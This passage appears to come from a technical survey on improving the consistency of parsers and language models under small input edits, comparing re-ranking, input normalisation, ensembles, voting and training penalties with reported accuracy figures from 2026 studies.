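| Semantic parser, larger language model | 3.2% | 2.7% | 0.7% |

Re-ranking also raised accuracy in all three cases, by less than one percentage point. But it prevented many repairs as well as flips. The published averages imply that a new seed alone corrected 3.8% of all sentences, while a new seed with re-ranking corrected 1.6%. For the semantic parser, re-ranking reduced this share from 4.5% to 2.5%. Re-ranking also requires the developer to keep both models in memory and generate ten outputs instead of one.

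These findings carry over only partly to changed inputs. The five cases apply in both settings, and re-ranking might be adapted. For a year swap, the parser could propose several trees for each version, and the system could choose the tree with the highest total score across versions. Cai and colleagues did not test this or examine whether the sentences whose parses change with the seed also get different parses after an edit.

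Counting only negative flips also misses many inconsistencies, because it leaves out changes from one error to another. These changes matter to a developer writing corrections. In the numeral study, the parser had got the original wrong in 281 of the 331 inconsistent training batches.

### Normalising the input

Replacing numbers with NNNN is a form of normalisation, which turns different inputs into the same text before the parser sees them. This works best when the edited detail carries no useful information. In *One Task, Many Interfaces*, Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026) replace each tool's name with a neutral one such as *function_01*, keep its description, and translate the model's call back afterwards. Renaming a tool then cannot change which one the model calls. The extra step adds little work, but the model has to rely on the descriptions, which is a problem if they are vague. A developer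 can similarly sort the columns in a database description before adding it to a prompt. Zhou and colleagues instead normalised the output, using a form that a program compiles into SQL.

A spelling corrector is the obvious tool for repairing misspellings. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested one on French questions with missing apostrophes, missing accents or typing errors. It had little accuracy to recover, because even the heavier edits, which changed about 5% to 10% of the words, lowered the six models' accuracy by only 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points. A corrector can also damage correct text, for example by changing an unusual name, so the tester should run it on clean sentences too.

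### Ensembles and votes

An ensemble averages the scores of several parsers, which reduces the effect of any one training run. Wang and colleagues combined four graph-based parsers that represented words differently. Attacks on the ensemble succeeded on 42% of sentences, compared with 46% for the best single parser, and LAS on unedited text rose from 95.4 to 95.6. Training on attacked sentences helped more, but developers can use an ensemble without predicting which edits will cause problems.

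The main drawback of an ensemble is the computation needed to run every parser on every sentence. *Distilling an Ensemble of Greedy Dependency Parsers into One MST Parser* reduces this by using the ensemble's votes to train a single parser. Some methods are too unstable to use without an ensemble. *Hierarchical Token Merging with Recursive Autoencoders for Unsupervised Grammar Induction* (2026) describes a system that learns grammar from sentences without trees. When only the seed changed, its score for valid parses ranged from 0.01 to 1.00, so the researchers combined 24 models.

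A developer can also have one parser process several versions of a sentence and return the most common tree. If the system always substitutes the same 50 years, its outputs will always match, as they do with NNNN, but it will need 50 times as much computation as a single parse. The vote would correct few errors. Stanza got the original version of 170 English training sentences wrong, and it parsed an average of only 0.54 of the 50 edited versions of each correctly. At most three of those sentences can have had correct trees for a majority of their edited versions.

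One possible repair for a language model is to run it several times and take a vote. *ReToolSQL* (2026) describes a system that writes 16 queries for a question and runs them on the database. It discards any that fail or return nothing, then picks a query from the largest group with the same result. This requires generating 16 queries instead of one, and it discards correct queries whenever the right result is empty.

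Voting works only if wrong answers are more varied than right ones. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports that a majority vote over three runs raised the accuracy of AI agents by no more than two percentage points, because the agents tended to repeat their errors. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, but left 38% to 46% of the questions unanswered.

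### Training that penalises disagreement

A developer can add a penalty during training whenever a model gives different outputs for equivalent inputs. If avoiding this penalty is the only goal, the model can do so by giving the same answer to everything. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) reports this failure in a model that answers yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. After training on agreement alone, the model answered yes to every question and its accuracy fell to chance.

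They then added a second term that rewarded correct answers. The share of questions whose answer changed after rewording fell from 14.6% to 4.4%. Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.3%, but with 158 questions that difference could be due to chance. On a second set of X-rays, the share of changed answers fell less, from 13.6% to 7.8%. The second term requires labelled answers, so the repair loses one of the main advantages of consistency testing, which is that it works without them.

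Tajdini and colleagues applied a similar penalty to tool calls. They showed a model two versions of a tool list, with different names, orders and extra tools, and penalised it for giving equivalent tools different probabilities. The accuracy of an ordinarily trained agent fell by nearly 25% when the tools changed in ways absent from training, and the new method recovered 10.5%. It also outperformed training on varied tool lists without the penalty. Part of the method requires generating an extra set of responses for every training prompt. The penalty covers only the choice of tool, so it does not apply when a model calls the right tool with the wrong year.

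The penalty does not always add much to ordinary training on varied inputs. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) tests it on a model that controls a robot. With training on reworded instructions alone, the success rate was 4.0 percentage points lower for reworded instructions than for the originals. With the penalty added, it was 2.8 points lower or 1.2 points higher, depending on the penalty's weight. Each figure is uncertain by about five or six points either way, so the experiment shows no clear benefit. Training for consistency can also make a model less sensitive to changes that matter, as SAFER did, so the developer should rerun the contrast pairs after any such repair.
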